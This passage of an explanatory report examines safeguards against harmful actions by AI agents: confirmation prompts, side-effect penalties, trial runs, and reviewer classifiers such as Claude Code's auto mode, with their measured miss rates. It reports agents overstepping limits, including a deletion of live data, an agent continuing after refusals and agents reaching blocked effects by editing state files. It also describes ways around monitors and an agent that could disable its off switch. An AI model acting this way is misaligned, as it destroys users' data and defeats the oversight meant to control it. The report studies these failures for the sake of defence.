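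Language models might also persuade households to cooperate in saving electricity. *LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulates a model that sends instructions about electricity use to agents representing households. Each household gains by leaving the saving to others, so cooperation is hard to sustain. Sending the instructions through the best-connected households worked better than using random or poorly connected ones. This advantage came from the network and not from the content of the message, so a mistaken instruction could spread just as well, although the simulation was about the benefits of coordination.

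### When similarity helps

Similarity helps when somebody finds a fault and can correct every copy. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the behaviour of all its users' agents in an afternoon, without asking the users to do anything. Netgear could not update its routers this way, so its fix did not reach all of them.

A bad change spreads just as fast, like the defective update to Microsoft's gateway servers in July 2026. The British regulations require that the maximum delay can be changed remotely. Raising it would slow the jump in demand across many chargers, but setting it to zero by mistake would remove the protection from all of them.

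Companies often limit this danger by giving a change to a small share of users first. That catches faults that appear in a single agent, but it can miss harm from agents acting together. If one per cent of the million homes received an update that made them charge at midnight, demand would jump by 70 megawatts, which a national grid would absorb without trouble. The full release would add 7,000 megawatts.

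Acting together can also help when somebody can see the whole system. During the flash crash, the futures exchange stopped all E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after. The regulators credit this halt with giving buyers time to return, whereas the separate pauses by trading firms had removed buyers from the market. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the halt caused the recovery, because the market's data service began labelling late trade reports as delayed at about the same time.

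The British regulations also make an exception to the random delay when a charger is providing a balancing service to the grid, because the operator may need an immediate response. If a million cars were charging when a grid lost 7,000 megawatts of supply, stopping them all at once could cover the loss. But doing so in Spain in April 2025 could have made the blackout worse, because the voltage was already too high.

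## Do confirmation prompts stop harmful actions?

Confirmation prompts stop some harmful actions, but people approve many others. In one 2026 experiment, people who had to approve every action approved 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond their instructions. In another, people who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests. More informative prompts worked better but took longer to read, so a user can manage only a few.

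Asking the user is still one of the most common safeguards. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found it in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Some products adjust the safeguard to the risk. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks before actions with real-world consequences, makes the user watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

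### What a prompt has to do

A prompt can prevent harm only if it comes before the action and shows what the action will do, and if the user reads and understands it. There was no prompt at PocketOS. Grigorev's agent told him which command it would run, but not what the command would delete. The manager in the prescription example approved the prompt without reading it. A more careful manager might have read the database's technical name and still not known what the database was for.

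For a confirmation prompt to prevent harm, the agent also has to obey the user's answer. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from an agent that was looking for a fault. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A refusal usually blocks one action and leaves the agent free to reach the same goal another way, which is a problem if the user objected to the result and not just the method.

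A prompt can also repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic's internal tests include cases where an agent mistook a shared resource for one that only its own tests used. If such an agent writes the prompt, it will tell the user that the resource is for testing. If the PocketOS agent had asked, "Delete the staging disk?", Crane might well have said yes.

Researchers found problems with software warnings long before agents existed. Felt and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, reported that few phone users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions an app asked for during installation. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depended strongly on their design. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, argue that agents have the same problems and add another, because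 the user may need to know about something the agent did ten steps earlier.

An agent's user also has more to do than someone installing an app. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must pursue their own goal while approving steps, checking the agent's choices and foreseeing the consequences.

### 711 warnings at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading company dismissed hundreds of warnings and then confirmed an order more than 3,000 times too large. The trader was a professional and no AI agent was involved, but two British financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated what was on the screen at each step. Each published its account in a *Final Notice* (2024).

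The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the second. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

The trader did check the total, but in a box that normally multiplied the number of units by their price. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the box showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other boxes on the same screen showed the true total.

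A window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were for hard blocks, which no trader could override. The other 646 were soft warnings, which the trader could dismiss together with one click. The only warning about the order's total size was at the bottom of the list, and it stated only that the total was unavailable because market data was missing. The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down.

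The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. A final confirmation window showed the total value of the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK" at 8:56 a.m., and an algorithm began selling the shares in small portions. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares had fallen to just over 4 per cent below its previous close. The trader discovered the mistake and cancelled the order at 9:10, after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

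The first window failed because it made the consequence hard to see. The second is harder to explain, because it showed the correct total and the trader still approved it. The trader had just seen the expected figure and may have had no reason to read the next one closely. Habit may also have contributed. After a smaller incident in 2020, a trader on the same desk said that the warning window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors found that year that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft warnings, so the company had little chance of learning which warnings traders had stopped reading.

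Alerts to other staff didn't help either. Within six seconds, the order triggered 284 alerts on the screen of a team that monitored trading. The person watching that screen was covering for colleagues on leave and did not raise the alarm. Others on the covering team phoned around and read the news to find out why the market was falling.

A fixed limit on the total value of an order would have blocked the entire $444 billion sale. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, but the company had never introduced it in London. The limit would have worked whether or not anyone read a warning, and no trader on that desk had a good reason to sell that many shares in one order.

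### Seven things nobody asked for

The Citigroup warnings were badly designed, so they can't show how people respond to a clear prompt. Ting Yan tested clear prompts in an August 2026 experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the user's tasks and seven that were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient.

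One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. In a second group, a model allowed eight of the necessary actions and left the user to decide on the other ten, which included all the overreach. People in the third group first gave the agent a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

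People who wrote rules, which were meant to give them more control, blocked less overreach than people who judged every action. The group with rules blocked about 40 per cent of it, while the group that judged every action blocked 59.6 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The group with rules also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

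The rules did so little because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which only postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and users usually approved the action then. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 at the prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The table gives the percentage of prompts that users approved for each overreach action.

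| Overreach action | User judges every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88 | 84 | 100 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35 | 50 | 61 |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35 | 36 | 59 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35 | 41 | 65 |
| Read private messages | 35 | 43 | 74 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32 | 39 | 61 |
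| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21 | 30 | 48 |
| All seven | 40 | 46 | 67 |

Some of this overreach was harmless. Many people would be glad if an assistant called the airport, and excluding that action lowers the first group's approval rate from 40 to 32 per cent. But about a third of that group also let the agent permanently delete a file, which the task did not require.

The last column partly reflects who saw the prompts. Someone who had answered "never" for private information received no prompt about it, so the people who were prompted may have been more willing to approve. This can't explain the whole difference, because even counting those automatic refusals, 60 per cent of all overreach went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40 per cent in the first group. Yan can't say why the rule-writers approved more. They may have felt that the rules were already protecting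 them, and they reported as much control as the other groups.

Some people also changed their minds at the prompt. Before the simulated day, participants judged a few of the same actions in the abstract. Participants in the group with rules later approved 24 of the 56 prompts they received for overreach that they had said the agent should never commit. A request to read bank transactions seems less intrusive when an assistant is helping with a trip budget than it does in a questionnaire.

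People probably approved the actions because they looked helpful and there was no strong reason to refuse. Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the whole session took about 11 minutes and nobody saw more than 18 prompts. However, nobody's real money or files were at stake, and people might be more careful with their own.

### Showing the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people refuse more unsafe actions when a prompt includes more information. Their 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies full invoice records into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless if the prompt shows only this last step.

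Each volunteer used one of four versions of the prompt. The most detailed, the consequence display, quoted the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, which was that the agent would now send the auditor an attachment that came from raw invoice records. It did not state that this broke the restriction. The third version listed the same facts in a chronological log.

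| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Harmless requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| The description and exact settings | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| All this, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

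Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The display's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 points lower among people who saw the display than among those who saw the log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. With 20 people per version, the experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of this size.

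The display did not help when the danger depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the display and 7 of 30 with the log. This is discouraging for infrastructure, where a deletion may do no harm until a monthly job tries to read the missing data.

In this experiment, an attacker caused the unsafe actions by planting instructions in material that the agent read. Users have much the same job when they review an accidental error, because the agent sends the same request to attach the wrong file whether it made a mistake or an attacker misled it. Seeing where a file came from should therefore help users in both cases.

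The quoted restriction carries over less well. In the experiment, the user had told the agent what not to do, so the volunteers could compare the action with those words. In many accidents, the user has given no such instruction. The manager of the prescription relay never told the agent to keep the pharmacies' addresses, because the manager didn't know the relay still needed them.

The volunteers also had more reason to be suspicious than most users, since half the requests were unsafe. Someone whose agent makes one dangerous request in a thousand will have approved hundreds of harmless ones before seeing it. Such users would probably approve more than 24 per cent of unsafe requests, even with the best display.

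### What a 93 per cent approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its prompts. This rate alone doesn't show whether users look at the prompts carefully, because most requests from a coding agent are harmless and a good reviewer should approve most of them. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent.

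Two people with the same approval rate can differ in how many harmful actions they stop. Suppose each receives 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and approves 930 (93 per cent). The first reads every request and refuses all ten harmful ones, along with 60 harmless ones that don't suit the task. The second refuses 70 at random and approves nine of the ten harmful ones.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careful either. In the November experiment, people shown the plainest prompt approved 91.7 per cent of harmless requests and 55 per cent of unsafe ones. If only one request in 100 had been unsafe, they would have approved about 91 per cent of all requests, close to the figure for Claude Code, while still approving more than half of the unsafe ones.

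A more useful figure would be the share of harmful requests that users approve. Anthropic has collected 52 real cases in which Claude went further than an employee wanted. In some, the employee refused the action at the time, and in others somebody flagged it afterwards. The company doesn't say how many cases were of each kind, so the share that staff caught at the prompt can't be calculated from them.

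### Fatigue and deadlines

Some software practitioners say they don't read every prompt. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of them about permission requests, allowing more than one answer. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skim them and 20.6 per cent approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher because the answers were self-reported.

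In interviews, practitioners described what makes them pay less attention to confirmation prompts. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained that an agent is hardly faster if its user has to click something every ten seconds. Deadlines have a similar effect. A developer with three hours left to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything," and planned to test the result and release it if it worked. The new program could pass that test even if the agent had deleted something else while making it.

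Practitioners neglect some prompts more than others. In the survey, 76.6 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they do so when a request is unexpected. Focusing on these requests is sensible, but it fails when a dangerous action looks routine. In one case collected by Zhong and colleagues, an ordinary setup command ran a hidden script.

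Many users avoid the prompts by approving a whole class of actions in advance, and experienced Claude Code users do this more often than new ones. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user lets an agent search for prices in a sales folder and clicks "Always Allow" to stop further prompts. The permission covers the search tool, not just that folder, so the agent can later search the user's entire home directory without asking.

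Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. A product that learned from a tired user's clicks would stop prompting for confirmation of the actions the user had stopped checking.

Showing fewer confirmation prompts could make people safer if the remaining prompts get more attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this by comparing a system that sends five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that sends 500. If the five riskiest-looking actions include 60 per cent of the harmful ones, and a fresh reviewer catches 80 per cent of those, the reviewer stops 48 per cent of all harmful actions. A reviewer who faces all 500 might catch only 10 per cent.

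The advantage depends on choosing the right five. If they included only a tenth of the harmful actions, the reviewer would stop 8 per cent, and would stop slightly more with the flood of prompts. The paper's own results also come from a model of fatigue, not from observing people. In Yan's experiment, people who received ten prompts blocked no more overreach than those who received 18, although that difference may be too small to matter. Nobody has yet shown in a long trial with real users that fewer prompts prevent more harm, but it is reasonable to expect given what practitioners say about their own attention.

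### Which prompts are worth keeping

Confirmation prompts are most useful for actions that are irreversible, spend money or affect other people. Prompts for reading ordinary files or making changes that the user can easily undo take up attention and prevent little harm. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the agent continues unless the user has cancelled.

The prompt should name what the user stands to lose. In the prescription example, the agent asked to remove "unused resources". It could have asked, "Delete the list of pharmacy addresses and all its backups? The relay last read it 27 days ago. You will not be able to restore it." A manager who knows nothing about databases could understand that. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether and how the user can reverse an action. Hossain and colleagues add that the software should take the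 details from the tool call, not from the agent's description, and check again if they change after the user has approved them.

Detailed prompts are practical only if there are few of them. In the November experiment, the consequence display took about 17 seconds longer than the plain prompt. That adds less than a minute a day for a user who sees three prompts, but about 28 minutes for one who sees 100, and most people would switch the prompts off at that point.

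A prompt can also reduce later prompts without giving the agent unlimited access. Li and colleagues' system offers choices such as allowing searches only in the current folder, and asks again when the agent tries to go beyond what was allowed. In a test, 16 participants gave these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they gave unlimited ones under the usual prompts, and 15 preferred the new system. The test did not measure whether participants avoided any harm.

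When the right answer is always no, as with a $444 billion order, a fixed limit is more reliable than asking the user. Most of the overreach that got through in Yan's experiment did so under the "ask" setting, which can seem like the cautious choice to a developer who isn't sure where to set a limit. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach and none of the necessary actions, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

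### What the user can't see

A careful user can read a clear prompt, understand it and still approve an action that harms other people, because the prompt can show only what some system has recorded and the agent or its software can look up. The relay company's logs would show that a monthly job reads the address list, but not that the clinics will all switch to the same rival if the relay stops, or that the rival has little spare capacity that morning.

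Experts face the same limit. Before the 2011 San Diego blackout, the technician in Arizona would not have learned about the transformers in the Coachella Valley from a prompt naming the exact line he might disconnect. DQE's engineers could have read and approved every route their optimiser produced without foreseeing the 2019 route leak.

A prompt would probably not have stopped E.ON's staff from connecting the busbars in 2006 either, because they would have answered it using their mistaken estimate of the effect. RWE's staff knew the line's true limit, but they would not have seen a prompt in E.ON's control room.

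## Can an agent predict the damage before it acts?

An agent can often predict what an action will do to its immediate target, but it seldom has the information to predict the effects on everything that relies on that target. In one 2026 test, software that tried out each command before accepting the result cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 72 to 8 per cent. But it would not have revealed that a prescription relay needed its address list on the first of the month.

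### Penalties for side effects

Early work on impact estimation concerned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. If the designer rewards the agent only for crossing a room quickly, it will walk into a vase in its way. Designers can't list everything an agent must leave alone, so researchers looked for a general way to penalize unnecessary changes.

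Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward at each step of

task reward − β × d,

where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible changes would prevent an agent from ever making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the eggs, but the second or two saved by walking through the vase can't outweigh the vase.

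Their measure of change, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0).

N is the number of states, and R is 1 if the agent can certainly reach state s and 0 if it never can. (In another version, R also falls as a state takes longer to reach.)

Suppose a disk holds two files, and the agent can delete files but not restore them. The disk has four possible states: both files, only the first, only the second, or neither. An agent that does nothing can still reach all four. If it deletes the second file, it can no longer reach two of the four, so the penalty is 0.5. If it deletes both files, it can no longer reach three, so the penalty is 0.75. A cruder measure considers only whether the agent can return to the original state, and gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases. Under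 that measure, an agent that had already deleted one file would have no reason to spare the other. If the agent could restore both files from a backup, the penalty for deleting them would be zero.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. The penalty for an action is

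Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The method divides this sum by the total of the "doing nothing" values, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the task reward.

Suppose an agent has to free disk space and can either delete or compress a file of old logs. The table gives invented values for three auxiliary goals.

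| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Delete the logs | Compress the logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the annual report | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Audit last year's activity | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Store new photographs | 4 | 7 | 6 |

Deleting the logs changes the values by 0 + 10 + 3 = 13, and compressing them changes the values by 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Dividing by 24 gives penalties of 0.54 and 0.13. If both actions complete the task, the agent will compress the logs.

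The extra room for photographs counts against the agent even though it is an improvement. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because an agent that expects its designers to switch it off could disable the switch. Doing so would increase its ability to achieve every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

The auxiliary goals don't have to include the goal people care about. In simulations on small grids, five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects. This works because many goals need the same things, so an agent that breaks an expensive machine reduces its ability to pursue most of them.

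### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can create new problems. One option is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt before the customer gets it. An office agent with the same baseline might try to stop a colleague from deleting an old email.

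Another option is to compare the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have smashed it. Without the agent, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

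Both research groups therefore prefer a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it later.

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed damage. In the prescription example, deleting the database made no visible difference for three days. The remedy is to simulate two futures, one in which the agent acts and then stays idle, and one in which it does nothing at all. Turner and colleagues' planning agents looked up to nine steps ahead, while Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all future steps, giving later ones less weight. A simulation that ran to the first of the month would show the relay working in one future and stopped in the other, but only if it included the monthly job.

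An agent can learn how every state leads to the next on a small grid, but not in a company's cloud account. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of the Q values. Its method also adjusts λ as results come in, with a statistical guarantee that limits the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes but not how bad the worst one is.

### Sorting actions by their consequences

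Developers of language-model agents more often ask a model to judge an action from a description of it, which requires a set of categories. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) developed ten general categories for actions in phone apps, with help from 12 experts. The categories include whether the action affects other people, whether the user can reverse it, and whether the user can tell that it worked. For example, someone who turns off a garden's watering system from a phone may not learn that the command failed until the water bill arrives.

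The experts found reversibility more complicated than a yes or no. Some messaging apps let the sender withdraw a message, but only within two minutes of sending it. A customer can easily cancel an order before it ships, but must return the goods afterwards. An action can also leave traces after it is reversed, such as a confirmation email for an order that no longer exists.

Two trained annotators agreed on whether an action was reversible for only 55.5 per cent of the recorded actions. They agreed 95 per cent of the time on an action's overall impact, which Zhang and colleagues defined by how much the annotator would want to be involved. People therefore seem better at recognising when they want to be involved in an action than at judging whether they could undo it. Five language models of the time predicted overall impact better when they had the list of categories, but they tended to overestimate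 it and were unreliable on the subtler categories.

Newer models are fairly good at classifying tools by what they do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 label 100 tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous, from their names, descriptions and input formats. It agreed with human annotators on the main kind of action for 90 per cent of the tools, and on whether a tool affects anything beyond the user's own environment for about 87 per cent. But the model labels each tool once and ignores the details of individual calls, so a tool that deletes disks gets the same label whether the disk is empty or holds every customer's bookings.

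### Simulations and trial runs

Software can judge a particular tool call by simulating its result. ToolEmu, an early system from 2024, has a language model write what the tool would have returned, so that researchers can find an agent's risky actions without damaging anything. The language model serves as a simple world model, a model that predicts how a system will respond to an action. Its prediction can be wrong when the real tool does something unexpected.

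*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a command programmers use to remove temporary files. The command follows instructions in a separate file, so the same command text can delete only temporary files in one project but delete the source code and its entire history in another.

Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a copy of the agent's workspace, which is isolated from the network, then runs the command and records which files it changed, which passwords or keys it read and which outside addresses it tried to contact. A second model receives a short report of these effects and compares them with the user's request. If the second model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

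The test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each was paired with a task that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table compares the observed effects with those the same reviewing model predicted from the command and the files it referred to.

| What the reviewing model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm (%) | Safe twins blocked (%) |
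| --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 71.6 | – |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6 | 61.8 |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9 | 61.8 |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8 | 1.0 |

Prediction prevented harm in only four more tasks than observation did, and it also blocked more than half of the harmless commands. People would probably switch off a system that obstructed them this often. With observation, the reviewer could tell harmful tasks from harmless ones.

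In one task, the user asked for a routine database update, but the command for it would also have deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and Caper blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update part. An inexperienced user could have understood the warning too, since a routine update shouldn't shrink a database by more than a third.

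A trial run is safe only if its effects stay inside the workspace. Caper cuts off the network because it can't undo a message or a request to another company's server. The PocketOS deletion was a single request to Railway, so a trial run would have shown the file that held the token and an attempt to contact Railway, but not which disk held live data. The reviewer might still have blocked the request because the token had nothing to do with the task.

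Some tools offer a dry run, which lists the changes they would make without making them. Terraform's "plan" command compares its written description and state file with the real servers, then lists what it would create, change or destroy. A plan to destroy everything in the restored state file would have listed the DataTalks.Club database by name. Unlike a language model's prediction, the list comes from the same software that will make the changes. However, somebody has to read it, and it covers only the resources that Terraform manages.

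### Auto mode in Claude Code

Software companies have started using a second model to review an agent's actions. Anthropic introduced this feature, auto mode, in Claude Code in March 2026 and has since made it the default for ordinary interactive sessions. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit most files in its project folder without review. Most other actions, including typed commands and requests to outside services, go to a second model called the classifier. Its quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower check with written reasoning then decides whether to block them.

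According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approving the action, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic also found that including both made the classifier worse at catching overreach. But without those results, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

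The classifier blocks many actions unless the user has clearly asked for them. These include Terraform's "destroy" command, changes to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage, and deletion of stored data that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. They also include any command to delete a folder when the classifier can't tell which folder would be deleted.

Another rule blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but lets it cancel jobs it started itself. In effect, the rule uses the start of the session as a baseline. It doesn't create the sushi problem because it restricts only the agent's own actions and gives the agent no reason to stop anyone else's.

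To lift a block, the user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous. These rules would have stopped the command that deleted the DataTalks.Club platform, although Grigorev might well have approved it anyway. Users can also tell the agent to wait before doing something, and the classifier will enforce this. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, so the instruction can be lost when the conversation is compacted.

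### How often auto mode is wrong

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff and on its collection of 52 real cases of overreach. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the ordinary calls and missed 17 per cent of the overreach, or about nine cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. The quick check alone missed 6.6 per cent of the overreach but blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary calls, so adding the slower check means far fewer interruptions for users but lets more overreach through.

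In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Even if a classifier rarely blocks harmless actions, most of its blocks can be false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier would block about eight of the dangerous ones and 40 of the harmless ones. A false alarm does little harm if the agent can find another way to finish the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code normally goes back to asking the user for approval.

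Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test, in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

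Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4 per cent of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

Independent researchers found much higher miss rates on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests about running computer systems. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves open which target to change, how far to go or how risky the action is. The table compares the results.

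| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed (%) | Safe actions blocked (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, real overreach and ordinary calls | 17 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | 11 | Not reported |
| AmPermBench, only actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3 | 31.9 |
| AmPermBench, all actions | 81.0 | Not reported |

More than a third of the actions in AmPermBench never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project folder. Auto mode allows these because programmers can usually undo them. But when the usual command wasn't available, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the files that record the state of a system. Editing these files can also change what a later command does, just as the old state file did at DataTalks.Club.

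Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous requests on purpose, so their 81 per cent miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary work. But the figure is more relevant to inexperienced users than to Anthropic's staff, because someone who doesn't know what is on a server can hardly tell an agent which parts to leave alone. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since April. After it fixed weaknesses that the safety company Apollo Research had found, the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

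Wu and colleagues tested auto mode in October on their tasks with hidden damage. Harm occurred in 62.7 per cent of the tasks, compared with 71.6 per cent with no review. When they replaced the classifier with Caper and kept everything else the same, the figure fell to 6.9 per cent. Neither the agent nor the classifier in this test was a Claude model, so the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product customers use. They support the view that a reviewer needs evidence of what a command does, which stricter rules about its wording won't replace.

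OpenAI has a similar reviewer in Codex, its programming agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of artificial cases of overreach and approved 99.1 per cent of real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. It reviews only actions that would leave the agent's isolated workspace, about 7 per cent of all actions in OpenAI's illustration. The company warns that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands.

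### What depends on the target?

A reviewer can judge an action correctly from all the evidence it has and still miss a cascade. In the prescription example, the command names a database. A dry run would show that the backups will be deleted too, and a trial run on a copy would confirm that the deletion works. Neither test would show that the relay will need the database in three days, let alone what the clinics will do when the relay stops. The most accurate estimate from local evidence would be the loss of one small database, unread for 27 days, so deleting it would seem reasonable.

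Some of the missing facts are easy to supply. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. Similarly, a hosting company could reply to a request to delete a disk with the number of programs connected to it, the time it was last read and the backups that would disappear. The host has this information, which the agent often lacks. At PocketOS, such a reply might have shown that the supposed test disk was serving live customers.

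A dependency map, a record of which systems use which others, would give a more complete answer. Terraform makes a partial map of the resources it manages so that it can create and delete them in a workable order. Companies can also build maps from network traffic and access logs, but logs include only activity from the period they cover. A map built from 27 days of logs would have missed the relay's monthly job, and even one built from a full year would miss a recovery system used only after a disaster.

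Auto mode's settings include a simpler map that people write by hand. Anthropic explains that an organisation can list the code repositories, storage areas and internet domains it trusts. The list helps the classifier judge whether data is going to the right place, but it doesn't show which services would stop if one of those storage areas disappeared.

Maps of the dependencies between different companies' systems can have serious gaps even where lives depend on them, as Texas utilities' lists of critical gas sites did in 2021. Owners also have reason to keep such maps secret, because an attacker could use them to find where to do the most damage. An ordinary user's agent is therefore unlikely to get access to one.

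Hines and colleagues' blackout simulations showed that even a complete map of a network is a poor predictor of how far a failure will spread. To predict a cascade, an agent would also need a working model of the network and current measurements of its load.

Power companies have such models for their own grids. The Imperial Irrigation District's model gave a correct warning before the 2011 San Diego blackout, but nobody was watching it. No comparable model covers the clinics, pharmacies and relay companies in the prescription example, because no single organisation runs them all.

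When no map of dependencies exists, a company can find hidden ones by experiment. Instead of deleting the database, the office manager's agent could block access to it and wait for more than a month. The relay would still stop on the first of the month, but an engineer could restore access within minutes of finding the cause. This test would miss a system that reads the database only once a year, and the interruption is itself a small outage. If the outage sets off a retry storm, restoring access may not end the storm.

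## What limits the damage when user and agent are both wrong?

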